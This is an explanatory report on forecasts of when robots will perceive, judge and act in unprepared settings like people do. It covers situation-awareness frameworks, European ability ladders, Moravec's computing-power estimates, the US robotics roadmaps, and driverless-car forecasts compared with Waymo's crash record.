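# Forecasts of when robots will understand and act on their surroundings as people do

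## What general awareness of surroundings means for a robot

*General context-awareness* is the ability to perceive an unprepared environment, judge what matters in it for the task and the people present, and act accordingly. Homes, streets and hospitals are unprepared, and people move about in them. Factory robots, by contrast, work in spaces that engineers have arranged around them, where parts arrive in the same place every time and fences keep people out. Most adults have enough context-awareness to walk into a stranger's house and make themselves useful. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters have published many estimates of when robots will be able to do the same. Few of these estimates are for the general ability itself, because there is no agreed test for it. Most are for a *milestone*, a specific and checkable achievement that stands in for the ability, and the choice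 of milestone can change the estimated date by many years.

### A kitchen the robot has never seen

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear a kitchen it has never been in. A pan of oil on the stove is still hot, though the burner is off. A child of about three is playing on the floor. A plate on the table has half a meal on it and a fork resting on the rim.

The robot first has to perceive the scene, which means finding the pan, the plate and the child, telling the counter from the stove, and keeping track of its own arm. Some of what it needs to know is not visible. In an ordinary camera image a hot pan looks much like a cold one, so the robot has to infer the heat from steam, a warning light, or having seen the burner on a minute earlier.

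Then the robot has to judge what these things mean. The instruction mentions neither the child nor the oil. The half-eaten meal might be rubbish, or it might be the lunch of someone who has gone to answer the door. A pushed-back chair and steaming food suggest the second. The pan needs washing, but its handle is over the edge, which makes it a danger to the child. The robot should therefore move the pan to the back of the stove first, then do the dishes, and clear the plate last or after asking the owner.

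Acting on a scene is a separate difficulty from understanding it. The robot must lift a heavy pan without spilling the oil, keep it away from a child, and stop if the child gets up. It could judge the whole scene correctly and still mishandle the pan, or handle objects skilfully but throw away someone's lunch because it misjudged the scene.

Experiments show that a system can recognize a hazard and still fail to act safely. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twenty control systems in 91 hazardous household scenes built for tabletop robots, counting hazardous actions as well as completed tasks. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized a household risk but did not act safely on it when controlling the robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier test, AgentSafe, where agents noticed hazards but failed to plan safely around them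 over longer sequences of actions.

It matters which ability a test measures. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a model moves through a simulated home and reports five kinds of hazards, such as curtains beside a lit stove or a kitchen knife on a TV stand where a child could reach it. The score measures how closely the model's list matches the actual hazards. A perfect score would be good evidence that the model can perceive and judge hazards, but not that a robot could put the knife away.

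### Context and situation awareness

Roboticists use the word "context" loosely. Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, call it "an ill-defined concept" and propose defining it as the configuration of elements that an agent perceives and experiences as relevant at a given moment in a particular situation. Some of these elements belong to the agent, such as a robot's battery charge and the temperature of its motors. Others belong to the environment, including what the objects in it allow the agent to do. The rest belong to the task and change whenever the agent switches tasks. For example, the exact position of a fork matters while the robot is picking it up but hardly matters while the robot is moving a pan.

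The useful part of this definition is relevance. A robot that identified everything in the kitchen but gave the fridge magnets the same weight as the child would not count as aware of context. But Valenzo and colleagues leave social and cultural context for later because they think self-regulation and the handling of objects should come first. This postpones much of what makes the kitchen hard for a robot, such as knowing whose lunch it is and whether a machine may steer a child away from the stove.

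*Situation awareness* is an older idea from the study of people in demanding jobs such as flying aircraft. In the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley defined three levels of it: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues, 2021) applies these levels to mobile robots. In a kitchen, a robot at the first level detects a pan and a child. At the second, it understands that the pan holds hot oil and that the child could reach it. At the third, it predicts that the child, who is walking towards the stove, will be there in a few seconds. The paper also divides understanding into what a robot can work out from its current sensor readings and what also requires memory. For example, a robot that remembers someone eating from a plate two minutes ago has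 a much better idea of what to do with it.

Endsley's levels stop short of action. General context-awareness, as this report uses the term, takes in all three of them and adds the doing.

Bavle and colleagues complained that roboticists had studied the pieces separately, and that the resulting methods worked only in specific environments. The first complaint applies less now, because many newer systems train a single network to go from camera image to movement. The results below on moved objects suggest that the second still holds.

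### The European ability levels

The most detailed attempt to grade these abilities is probably the *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap For Robotics in Europe* (2015). Expert groups convened by euRobotics, an industry and research association, wrote it as a reference for applicants for European Union research funding. It describes nine abilities of a whole robot, among them perception, manipulation and cognitive ability, and divides several of them into scales of numbered levels. The table shows six of the scales relevant to the kitchen, and its last column applies the top level of each to the kitchen.

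| Ladder | A low step | The top step | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–8) | 2: detects fixed markers such as barcodes | 8: infers properties of an object, person or scene that it cannot observe directly | The pan is hot |
| Scene perception (0–6) | 2: identifies static structures | 6: detects an object moving in a static environment | The child has got up |
| Interpretation (0–9) | 3: separates objects from the background | 9: reads the surroundings in terms of what they allow | The draining board will not hold a full pan |
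| Envisioning (0–8) | 1: predicts its own motion relative to still objects | 8: foresees how a user will respond to events | A parent will rush in if something crashes |
| Human interaction (0–7) | 1: follows fixed commands | 7: works out what a user needs, with or without a command | The diner wants the plate left alone |
| Dependability (0–7) | 1: depends on how long its parts last | 7: predicts that a planned action may cause a failure, and acts first | The wrist motor is too weak for this pan |

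The top steps vary in difficulty. Current software routinely spots moving objects, while working out an unspoken wish is a large part of what people mean by common sense. The second-highest step on the envisioning ladder is also demanding, since it requires the robot to assess what events around it mean for its users' safety. The drafters warned that combining the different parts of cognitive ability into a single rating would probably mislead.

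The ladders also lack pass marks. Many steps require only performance "appropriate to the task", and the drafters list conditions that make any step harder to reach, including clutter, long periods of operation, high risk and a lack of prior knowledge. A robot might infer hidden properties well in a bare room with ten familiar objects but badly in a family kitchen. The ladders are a good checklist of what general context-awareness involves, but a forecaster who wrote "level 8 perception by 2032" would still need to specify the setting and how often the robot must succeed.

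### From camera image to movement

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what it senses into what it does, and today it is usually a trained neural network. A common kind is the *vision-language-action model*. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe how engineers take a model trained on web images and text, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot movements. Given camera images and an instruction, the resulting model typically produces a short run of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model receives new images. Engineers hope that knowledge from the web, such as the fact that pans on stoves get hot, will carry over to the robot's actions.

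A newer family, *world-action models*, usually starts from a model that generates video. These policies predict what the robot should do and also how the scene will change, which is close to Endsley's third level. Kadam and Parsa report that the video-based models capture physical change better, while the language-based ones are better at following instructions and reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced for robotics in October 2026, is instead a general model that controls robot arms by planning the task and writing control code.

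*Teleoperation* means that a person controls the robot from a distance. It is the main source of training data, because the recordings give the policy examples of successful attempts to learn from. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A video of a teleoperated robot clearing a kitchen shows what the robot's body can do, but the operator is doing all the perceiving and judging.

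*Transfer* means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and general context-awareness depends on it almost by definition. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) takes a base task, "put carrot on plate", and sorts possible changes to it into visual, semantic and behavioral ones, which can overlap. Dimming the lights is a visual change, and rewording the instruction is a semantic one. Raising the plate is both visual and behavioral, because the arm must also reach differently. Moving the task to a new kitchen makes all three kinds of change at once.

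A robot can fail at a task it has learned when its surroundings change only slightly. LIBERO is a widely used *benchmark*, a fixed set of simulated tasks on which researchers compare systems. π0 and another model, OpenVLA, both scored above 90% on it. Kadam and Parsa report that both models fell to 0% when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The later π0.5 did better but still scored only 38% on one group of tasks.

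### What a forecast has to fix

Nobody could settle a bet on the forecast "Robots will be able to clear a kitchen by 2030" unless the forecaster first specified three things.

To test a robot's general awareness of its surroundings, someone has to choose the kitchens, decide whether a child will be present, set a time limit, and decide whether a remote operator may help and whether stopping to ask counts as a failure. Researchers have not agreed on these choices. According to Kadam and Parsa, there is no single accepted benchmark for vision-language-action models, and real-world tests differ so much between laboratories that their results are rarely comparable. Limiting where a robot works makes a test easier, and driverless taxi companies do this by keeping to approved areas. Even tests in homes the robot has not seen before may cover only a few chores.

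A definition also needs a standard of reliability. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time, used once a day, fails three or four times a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the failure, so a sensible standard would count nuisances, such as a forgotten cup, separately from dangers, such as spilled hot oil that could scar a child. "As well as a person" is also a fair standard, once someone has measured how well people do in the same kitchens.

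Checking that a robot meets a high standard also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. If the claim is about unfamiliar kitchens, each trial needs a new kitchen. The European roadmap named testing as the key barrier to greater dependability because testing requires exposure to the real working environment.

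The last is the event that counts. A first demonstration requires one success, possibly after many failed takes. Reliable performance requires a success rate over many trials. Wide use requires buyers, factories, repair services and a price that people will pay. The roadmap illustrates the distance between these events with a nine-level scale of technological readiness, applied to a robot that helps people at home. At level 4 the robot works in a laboratory. At level 6 it works in one home with engineers on hand, at level 7 a service provider takes it through several homes, and at level 9 local care authorities can lease it. The roadmap's expected pace for a funded project is at least one level every two to three years. At that minimum pace, getting from one supported home to a lease takes six to nine years, and even then the robot may be rare.

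Some invented numbers show the effect on dates. Suppose that in year 0 a robot fails in half of unfamiliar kitchens with a hot pan, a child and a half-eaten meal, and in one in eight with no people and only cold dishes. Suppose also that both failure rates halve every year, that companies start selling the robot when it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and that it then takes another eight years to get into one home in ten.

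| Event | Empty kitchen, cold dishes | Hot pan, child, half-eaten meal |
|---|---|---|
| First success on film | Year 0 or earlier | Year 0 or earlier |
| 90% success | Year 0.3 | Year 2.3 |
| 99% success | Year 3.6 | Year 5.6 |
| 99.9% success | Year 7 | Year 9 |
| In one home in ten | Year 15 | Year 17 |

Two forecasters could agree on every number here and still publish dates 17 years apart for robots that can clear a kitchen. The assumption of steady halving is probably optimistic, because as a robot improves, a larger share of its remaining failures comes from rare situations, on which it has little data. If progress slows for that reason, the dates in the lower rows will be later, but the date in the first row will not change.

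## Early forecasts from computing power and research roadmaps

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict when capable robots would arrive by working out how much computing a brain does and when affordable computers would match it. From 2009, groups of American researchers published *roadmaps*, which list what robots should be able to do in five, ten and fifteen years. Enough of these dates have passed to check the forecasts. Moravec was about right on when the computing power would arrive, but robots did much less with it than he expected. Robots mostly met the roadmap targets for hands and laboratory work, but not those for homes.

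### Moravec's paradox

By the 1960s, programs that reasoned or played games could match a human beginner at one narrow task. In the same decade, computers connected to cameras and mechanical arms did far worse than a toddler at handling objects, taking hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black tabletop and often failing. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. Tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are comparatively easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room, are hard for machines.

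Moravec used evolution to explain why people are so much better at perception and movement than at arithmetic. Animals have depended on the first two skills for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has made their brains extremely good at them. Arithmetic is recent, and people do it with tens of billions of neurons that are badly suited to the job, managing about one digit a second. Early research computers seemed good at arithmetic by comparison, although they ran at only about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Moravec calculated that a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than such a computer.

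If robots saw badly because they lacked computing power, Moravec had reason to expect them to improve as computing got cheaper. They had improved so little before 1990, he argued, because laboratories had used the falling cost of computing to buy smaller and cheaper machines, which kept the power available to a robot at about 1 MIPS for decades. That power then rose to 10, 100 and 1,000 MIPS, and experimental robots began to map unfamiliar offices.

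### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's calculation, as he gave it in 2003, has five steps:

1. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contains circuits that detect edges and motion. It reports on about a million regions of the image ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each similar detection. The retina's work is therefore worth more than 1,000 MIPS.
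3. The retina is a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres across, so it weighs a few hundredths of a gram. Scaling up by weight gives about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue.
4. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams. That comes to 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.
5. A personal computer in 2003 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so it was 100,000 times too weak. Closing the gap takes about 17 doublings. Computing power at a given price had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, and Moravec expected affordable computers to reach the human level in another 20 or 30 years, between 2023 and 2033.

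The estimate depends most on the third step, which assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec himself called this extrapolation risky. He used the retina because scientists understood it well enough to compare it with a program.

Moravec also compared the progress of robots with the pace of evolution. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and he thought robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, the remaining 350 million years of evolution to human brains would take robots about 35 years, until roughly 2038. This is a weak check because it assumes that engineering difficulty tracks evolutionary time and that the robots of 2003 had caught up with a guppy, which feeds itself and avoids predators without human help.

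### Four generations of robots

Moravec laid out four generations of "universal robots" and expected the fourth, which would match people, to arrive 20 to 30 years after computing power reached the human level.

| Generation | Animal | Computing power | Expected by | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | About 2020 | Almost any simple chore, if someone has programmed it |
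| Second | Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | About 2033 | Learn from success and failure on the job |
| Third | Monkey | 10 million MIPS | About 2043 | Rehearse actions in a simulation of things and people |
| Fourth | Human | 300 million MIPS | About 2053 | Abstract and generalize |

A slide on Carnegie Mellon University's *2030* page gives a similar date for the second generation of robots, which it describes as comparable in competence to larger mammals.

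General context-awareness would come with the third generation at the earliest. Those robots would have models of what things are for, what they are worth and what people want. In Moravec's example, a robot explains that it put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. It might also realize that someone is coming back for a half-eaten lunch. A first-generation robot would handle only the situations its programmers had thought of.

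Moravec expected working robots to find their way reliably through unfamiliar surroundings in less than a decade, even before the first generation arrived. He thought about 1,000 MIPS, a guppy's brainpower, would be enough to guide them. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) reported that fleets of 1,000 to 10,000 robots were working in single installations such as warehouses. These robots planned their routes in real time and avoided obstacles, but they only partly met Moravec's forecast because they relied on maps and worked in fairly structured settings.

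Even the first generation of robots did not arrive by the date Moravec forecast. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021), the 2020 edition of the same roadmap, reported that the best-selling home robots were still vacuum and floor cleaners. Companion robots were about to enter the market, but almost all of them could do only a limited set of tasks. Moravec had predicted the vacuum cleaners fairly accurately, including the docking station where they empty their dust, but the person-sized robot for almost any simple chore had not appeared.

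Progress has not followed his order either. He expected dependable all-purpose chore robots to come first, but many of today's robot policies already learn from examples, and world-action models predict how a scene will change, which resembles the mental rehearsal of his third generation.

### Where the forecast broke down

Computing power grew about as fast as Moravec expected. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale in 2020 for $699, performs about 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is 30 million MIPS, 3,000 times the lizard's level and above the monkey's. This comparison overstates the card's performance, because the card does many identical operations at once, whereas Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions. But such cards are well suited to image processing.

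Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power may well be wrong, and nobody can test it properly until some robot matches an animal. But an error in that estimate cannot by itself explain why his forecast missed in 2020. Even if nervous tissue did a thousand times more computing per gram than he thought, the card would still have been powerful enough to match a lizard.

Greater computing power did not bring the expected competence. Moravec assumed that once cleaning robots sold well, companies would add arms and programmers would write software for picking up clutter, fetching things and opening doors. But nobody knew how to write that software well enough. *Next Generation Robotics*, a 2016 review of progress by Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, reported abundant data and processing power but limited success in turning data into information that machines could act on. It added that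 many impressive robots worked only under tightly constrained conditions and were "at best 'demos'".

Engineers now train policies on recorded examples instead of writing out every step. This solves part of the problem, but much of the data comes from people teleoperating robots, and cheaper chips do not lower the cost of that labor. Moravec's calculation also left out hands and touch sensors.

### The US robotics roadmaps

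Unlike Moravec, who at least showed his reasoning, the roadmap drafters relied on the judgment of assembled experts and mostly did not explain how they arrived at their dates. The blog post *US updates its Robotics Roadmap* (2013) criticized the 2013 edition for having no references. That was slightly unfair, since the manufacturing chapter has a reference list, but the service chapter, which covers home robots, does not.

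Henrik Christensen, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the first edition of the roadmap. According to *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009), more than 140 people from industry, national laboratories and universities took part, mainly through four workshops in 2008, and the organizers presented the findings to a congressional caucus in May 2009. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2012) reported that the roadmap gave expected targets for five, ten and fifteen years ahead in each research area. New editions followed in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024.

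The table compares nine targets from the 2013 edition, set for 2018 or 2023, with what happened. The last row is an older forecast. According to *The Types of Service Robotics* (2011), workshop participants agreed that robots with general autonomy in a wide variety of applications were 10 to 15 years away. This source is an unsigned blog post that seems to copy the 2009 edition, so that row's wording and dates are less certain than the rest.

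| Due | Target | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Simple hands with few joints grasp objects robustly with the whole hand | Met | Researchers had built such a hand by 2014 |
| 2018 | Robots in laboratories get around safely and do simple picking and placing | Met | The PR2 research robot did both by 2012 |
| 2018 | Robots find hundreds of objects in clutter and perceive robustly in homes and hospitals | Partly met | Image recognition improved greatly, but home robots still lacked awareness in 2020 |
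| 2018 | Robots apply a learned skill when conditions change slightly | Partly met | Robots learned from demonstrations, but much later models could still fail when objects moved slightly |
| 2023 | Hands with ten or more joints do limited dexterous manipulation | Met in laboratories | A five-fingered hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube in 2019 |
| 2023 | Robots plan movements reliably from an incomplete map, climb stairs and recover from some failures | Partly met | Legged robots climbed stairs, but standard planning methods still struggled in unknown places |
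| 2023 | Perception supports automated production in small batches | Partly met | Vision-guided picking improved, but most assembly lines still avoided the need for awareness |
| 2023 | A robot learns a complex task, such as preparing a meal in a regular home, from demonstrations | Missed | A research robot learned to sauté shrimp, in work published in January 2024 |
| 2023 | Robots with arms work safely with people in all homes, hotels, schools and care homes | Missed | Home robots were mostly floor cleaners |
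| 2019–2024 | Robots have general autonomy in a wide variety of applications | Missed | Most demonstrations in 2026 were still for specific tasks and settings |

The marks for hands are the most generous. Cairnes, Ford and colleagues describe the Pisa/IIT SoftHand of 2014, in which a single motor closes five fingers around an object. RightHand Robotics sold another simple design from the period. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube demonstration used a much more complex hand and certainly meets the drafters' requirement, which was only for "limited" dexterity. But according to *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, the most common robot hands can only open and close, which is enough for a wide range of tasks but makes door handles and long, thin objects difficult.

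Comparisons with small children show roughly how far robots had to go. UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education* (2016) compared the grasp of the most advanced robots to that of a one-year-old. The 2016 progress review said industrial robots lacked the dexterity of a three-year-old playing with Lego. The roadmap's 2020 edition still called for new research to get closer to "the dexterity of a young child".

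Robots still struggled in unfamiliar places, even to move an arm without hitting anything. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots use neural motion planning to navigate challenging obstacles in unfamiliar environments*, from September 2024, the doctoral student Murtaza Dalal explains that classic planning methods break down when a robot lacks complete knowledge of its surroundings. They are also slow, because they may have to check for collisions thousands or millions of times. Dalal's group instead trained a planner on millions of simulated environments. This was a promising way to meet the 2023 target, although it came a year late.

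The mark for small batches is based on ordinary factory practice. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2023) describes assembly lines that companies still kept highly structured. These lines do not show how well the best available robot perception works, so the mark could reasonably be higher or lower.

The roadmap's own drafters provided some of the strongest evidence against its forecasts for homes. In the 2020 edition, Christensen and colleagues wrote that robots needed "a leap in performance" in situational awareness, robustness and range of services before they could help elderly people live independently. Stanford's Mobile ALOHA, the robot that cooked shrimp, came close to the target for meals, but it demonstrated only one dish rather than a full meal, and it was not a product.

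Rodney Brooks co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot and spoke at the launch of the first roadmap. His rule, given in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025), is that a robot needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. By that rule, a dependable robot cook would arrive in 2034 at the earliest.

The 2013 edition's main fifteen-year target, due in 2028, comes close to general context-awareness. Robots would handle objects at high speed, without collisions, in "completely novel, unstructured, dynamic environments". They would build their own understanding of a place, explore it when necessary, and cope with being pushed. A separate target for the same year, a companion robot that recognizes what its user intends, covers judging the needs of the people present. *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review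 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most demonstrations still showed robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings, and that robots typically worked 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. Robots are therefore unlikely to meet the main target, as written, by 2028.

### What happened to the dates

Some of the dates moved later with each new edition. The 2009 edition apparently gave 10 to 15 years for general autonomy. The 2013 edition gave the same range, according to a summary by myForesight, a Malaysian foresight organization, which moved the date from 2019–2024 to 2023–2028.

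The forecast date for driverless cars also moved back. The 2013 roadmap predicted that within ten years they would cope safely with other vehicles breaking down and reach a safe state if their own sensors failed. Bigelow (2016), in *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*, quotes almost the same words from the 2016 edition, with a date of 2026. Two chapters of the 2013 edition, written by different workshops, also disagreed with each other. The manufacturing chapter predicted that cars would drive as safely as people in any modern, well-marked city by 2018, while the service chapter called the fully autonomous car "decades away".

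The date for the broadest prediction, that robots would become as ubiquitous as computers, also slipped. In March 2013, domain-b's *Robots to spur economy, improve quality of life, keep responders safe* (2013) reported Christensen's message to Congress that this would happen over the next 15 years, or by 2028. The roadmap itself gave the vaguer "over the next decades". *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) described this as likely "within the next decade", or by 2034, six years later than Christensen's date.

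Specific targets also became less prominent. The overview of the 2013 edition presents its 5-, 10- and 15-year goals as one of its major findings. The executive summaries of the 2020 and 2024 editions describe research needs, market trends and policy recommendations, but give no dates by which robots should have particular abilities.

### Forecasts that ask for funding

The roadmaps are openly requests for public money. Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013) credits the first with inspiring the National Robotics Initiative, a $50 million federal research program launched in 2011. The updated roadmap came with a request that Congress invest in perception, planning, dexterous manipulation and safe behavior, according to The Robot Report's *Updated robotics roadmap presented to US Congress*. The initiative had ended by 2024, and that year's drafters wanted a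 similar program to replace it. They predicted that robots would transform society but warned that, as things stood, this would not happen in the United States.

Anyone making such a request has a reason to describe a problem as unsolved but within reach. A robot hand that will be ready next year does not need a federal program, and it is hard to persuade Congress to pay for one that will be ready in 2080. A forecast of five to fifteen years helps the request, however hard the problem really is.

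The drafters also made their targets conditional on "sustained research and development" without saying how much, so they can always blame a missed target on too little government spending. According to the 2016 progress review, the initiative had by then supported more than 200 projects with over $150 million. The 2024 edition reports that the annual budget had been more than $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with that total. The roadmaps alone don't show whether twice the money would have produced a robot cook by 2023.

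The need for funding probably doesn't fully explain the early dates, because some researchers were just as optimistic outside the roadmaps. In UPI's *Helper robots seen within 10 years* (2010), Ashutosh Saxena of Cornell University expected people to be buying assistive robots for the price of a car or less in five to ten years. Saxena, who later took part in the 2012 service workshop for the 2013 edition, was working on robots that could tidy a room or unload a dishwasher without human help. However, universities also have reasons to publicize optimistic forecasts.

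The roadmaps are a better guide to which problems are hard than to when they will be solved. The 2013 roadmap text on service robots noted that robots could locate objects well but had little understanding of what the objects were, and that autonomous manipulation worked in carefully engineered places but could not handle the variety of open ones. Later results fit both observations. Robots met targets for components and laboratory tasks more often than targets for dependable work around untrained people. The published dates for home robots are best treated as the earliest plausible ones, since robots fully met none of the targets in the table that involve homes.

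## Driverless cars, their forecasts and their record

Driverless cars are probably the best-documented case of machines that have to understand an open environment full of people. Companies publicly announced when the cars would arrive, and most of those dates were wrong. Regulators collect figures on the cars, and researchers have compared their crashes with those of human drivers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in parts of American and Chinese cities, and Waymo, the largest American operator, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But its cars still request help from remote staff in uncertain situations, and some of their worst mistakes involve scenes that a person would understand at a glance.

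### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard. Fifteen vehicles entered and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, went 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in October 2005, and Stanford University's car Stanley won in just under seven hours.

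The desert courses had no traffic. DARPA held the third race in November 2007 on a disused air base in Victorville, California. The cars had about six hours to cover some 60 miles of streets, obeying traffic rules and sharing the road with each other and with human drivers. There were no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car Boss won.

Driverless cars went from covering 7 miles of desert to driving through a mock town in under four years, which made the remaining problems look small. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

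### What companies announced

| Company and year | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people can experience it | 2017 | Partly met: selected Phoenix residents got rides in 2017, with staff at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Autonomous driving in "multiple vehicles by the year 2020" | 2020 | Missed: Nissan sold driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
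| Ford, 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed: Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Autonomous cars will provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" | 2021 | Missed: Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale in dense urban environments" | 2019 | Missed: its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
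| Tesla, 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed: a small service began in Austin in 2025, with a monitor in each car |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews a larger set of twenty forecasts that industry executives had made as of 2017, with similar results. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late. He chose the twenty forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so they are not a fair sample of industry opinion. He also judges them strictly and does not call a taxi driverless if it relies on remote helpers. But most of the forecasts in the table would still fail under a more lenient standard.

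The meaning of "self-driving car" changed as the forecast dates passed. In 2017, as Brooks recalls, it meant a car that a family could own and send wherever it liked. Now it mostly means a taxi that works inside an approved area. Engineers call this level 4 automation, in which the car needs no human driver within set limits of place and weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and Brooks knows of no company that claims it. A forecast of paid rides in one well-mapped suburb by 2020 would have been accurate, but all six companies predicted more than that.

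### The service in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

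A driverless car service that "operates in" a city may cover only a small part of it. In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, Herger (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates for September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. The Los Angeles service covered a little over 310 of the county's more than 10,000 square kilometres.

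The best figures come from California, where the state regulator publishes them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, nearly half of them with no passenger. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in a quarter, so Waymo's share was about 0.04%.

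Its American rivals are much smaller. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, was running free services in small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla had only eight active robotaxis in Austin in one week of September (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*). In October Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven 4.99 million kilometres in seven cities without an injury, and said it would expect human drivers to have nine injury crashes over that distance (DoNews 2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*). An employee was probably in the car for much of that distance, since by July Tesla had claimed only 380,000 miles (about 610,000 kilometres) without one (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

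China has services on a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu, the largest operator there, said its Apollo Go taxis had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
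|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes it must legally report to the federal safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

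The breakdown by type of crash is more informative about context-awareness. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. Avoiding these crashes depends on predicting what other people will do in the next few seconds, which is the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%, probably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

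An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's researchers chose the methods for both comparisons, but other researchers can check the newer figures because the crash reports are public.

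The figures have limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, a constraint analysts raised in Quartz (2026). American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few for a firm comparison of deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so past miles may be weak evidence about the current car. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone, which makes it an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver.

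The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had serious trouble this year.

### Maps, chosen areas, sensors and remote staff

Before opening in a new city, Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The map records things that rarely change, such as lanes, curbs and traffic lights, so the cars can use their sensors mainly to detect what moves or differs from the map. Waymo then expands service in steps. Its *From the road* (2026) reports that in Dallas the company opened to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, and plans to add freeways after more tests.

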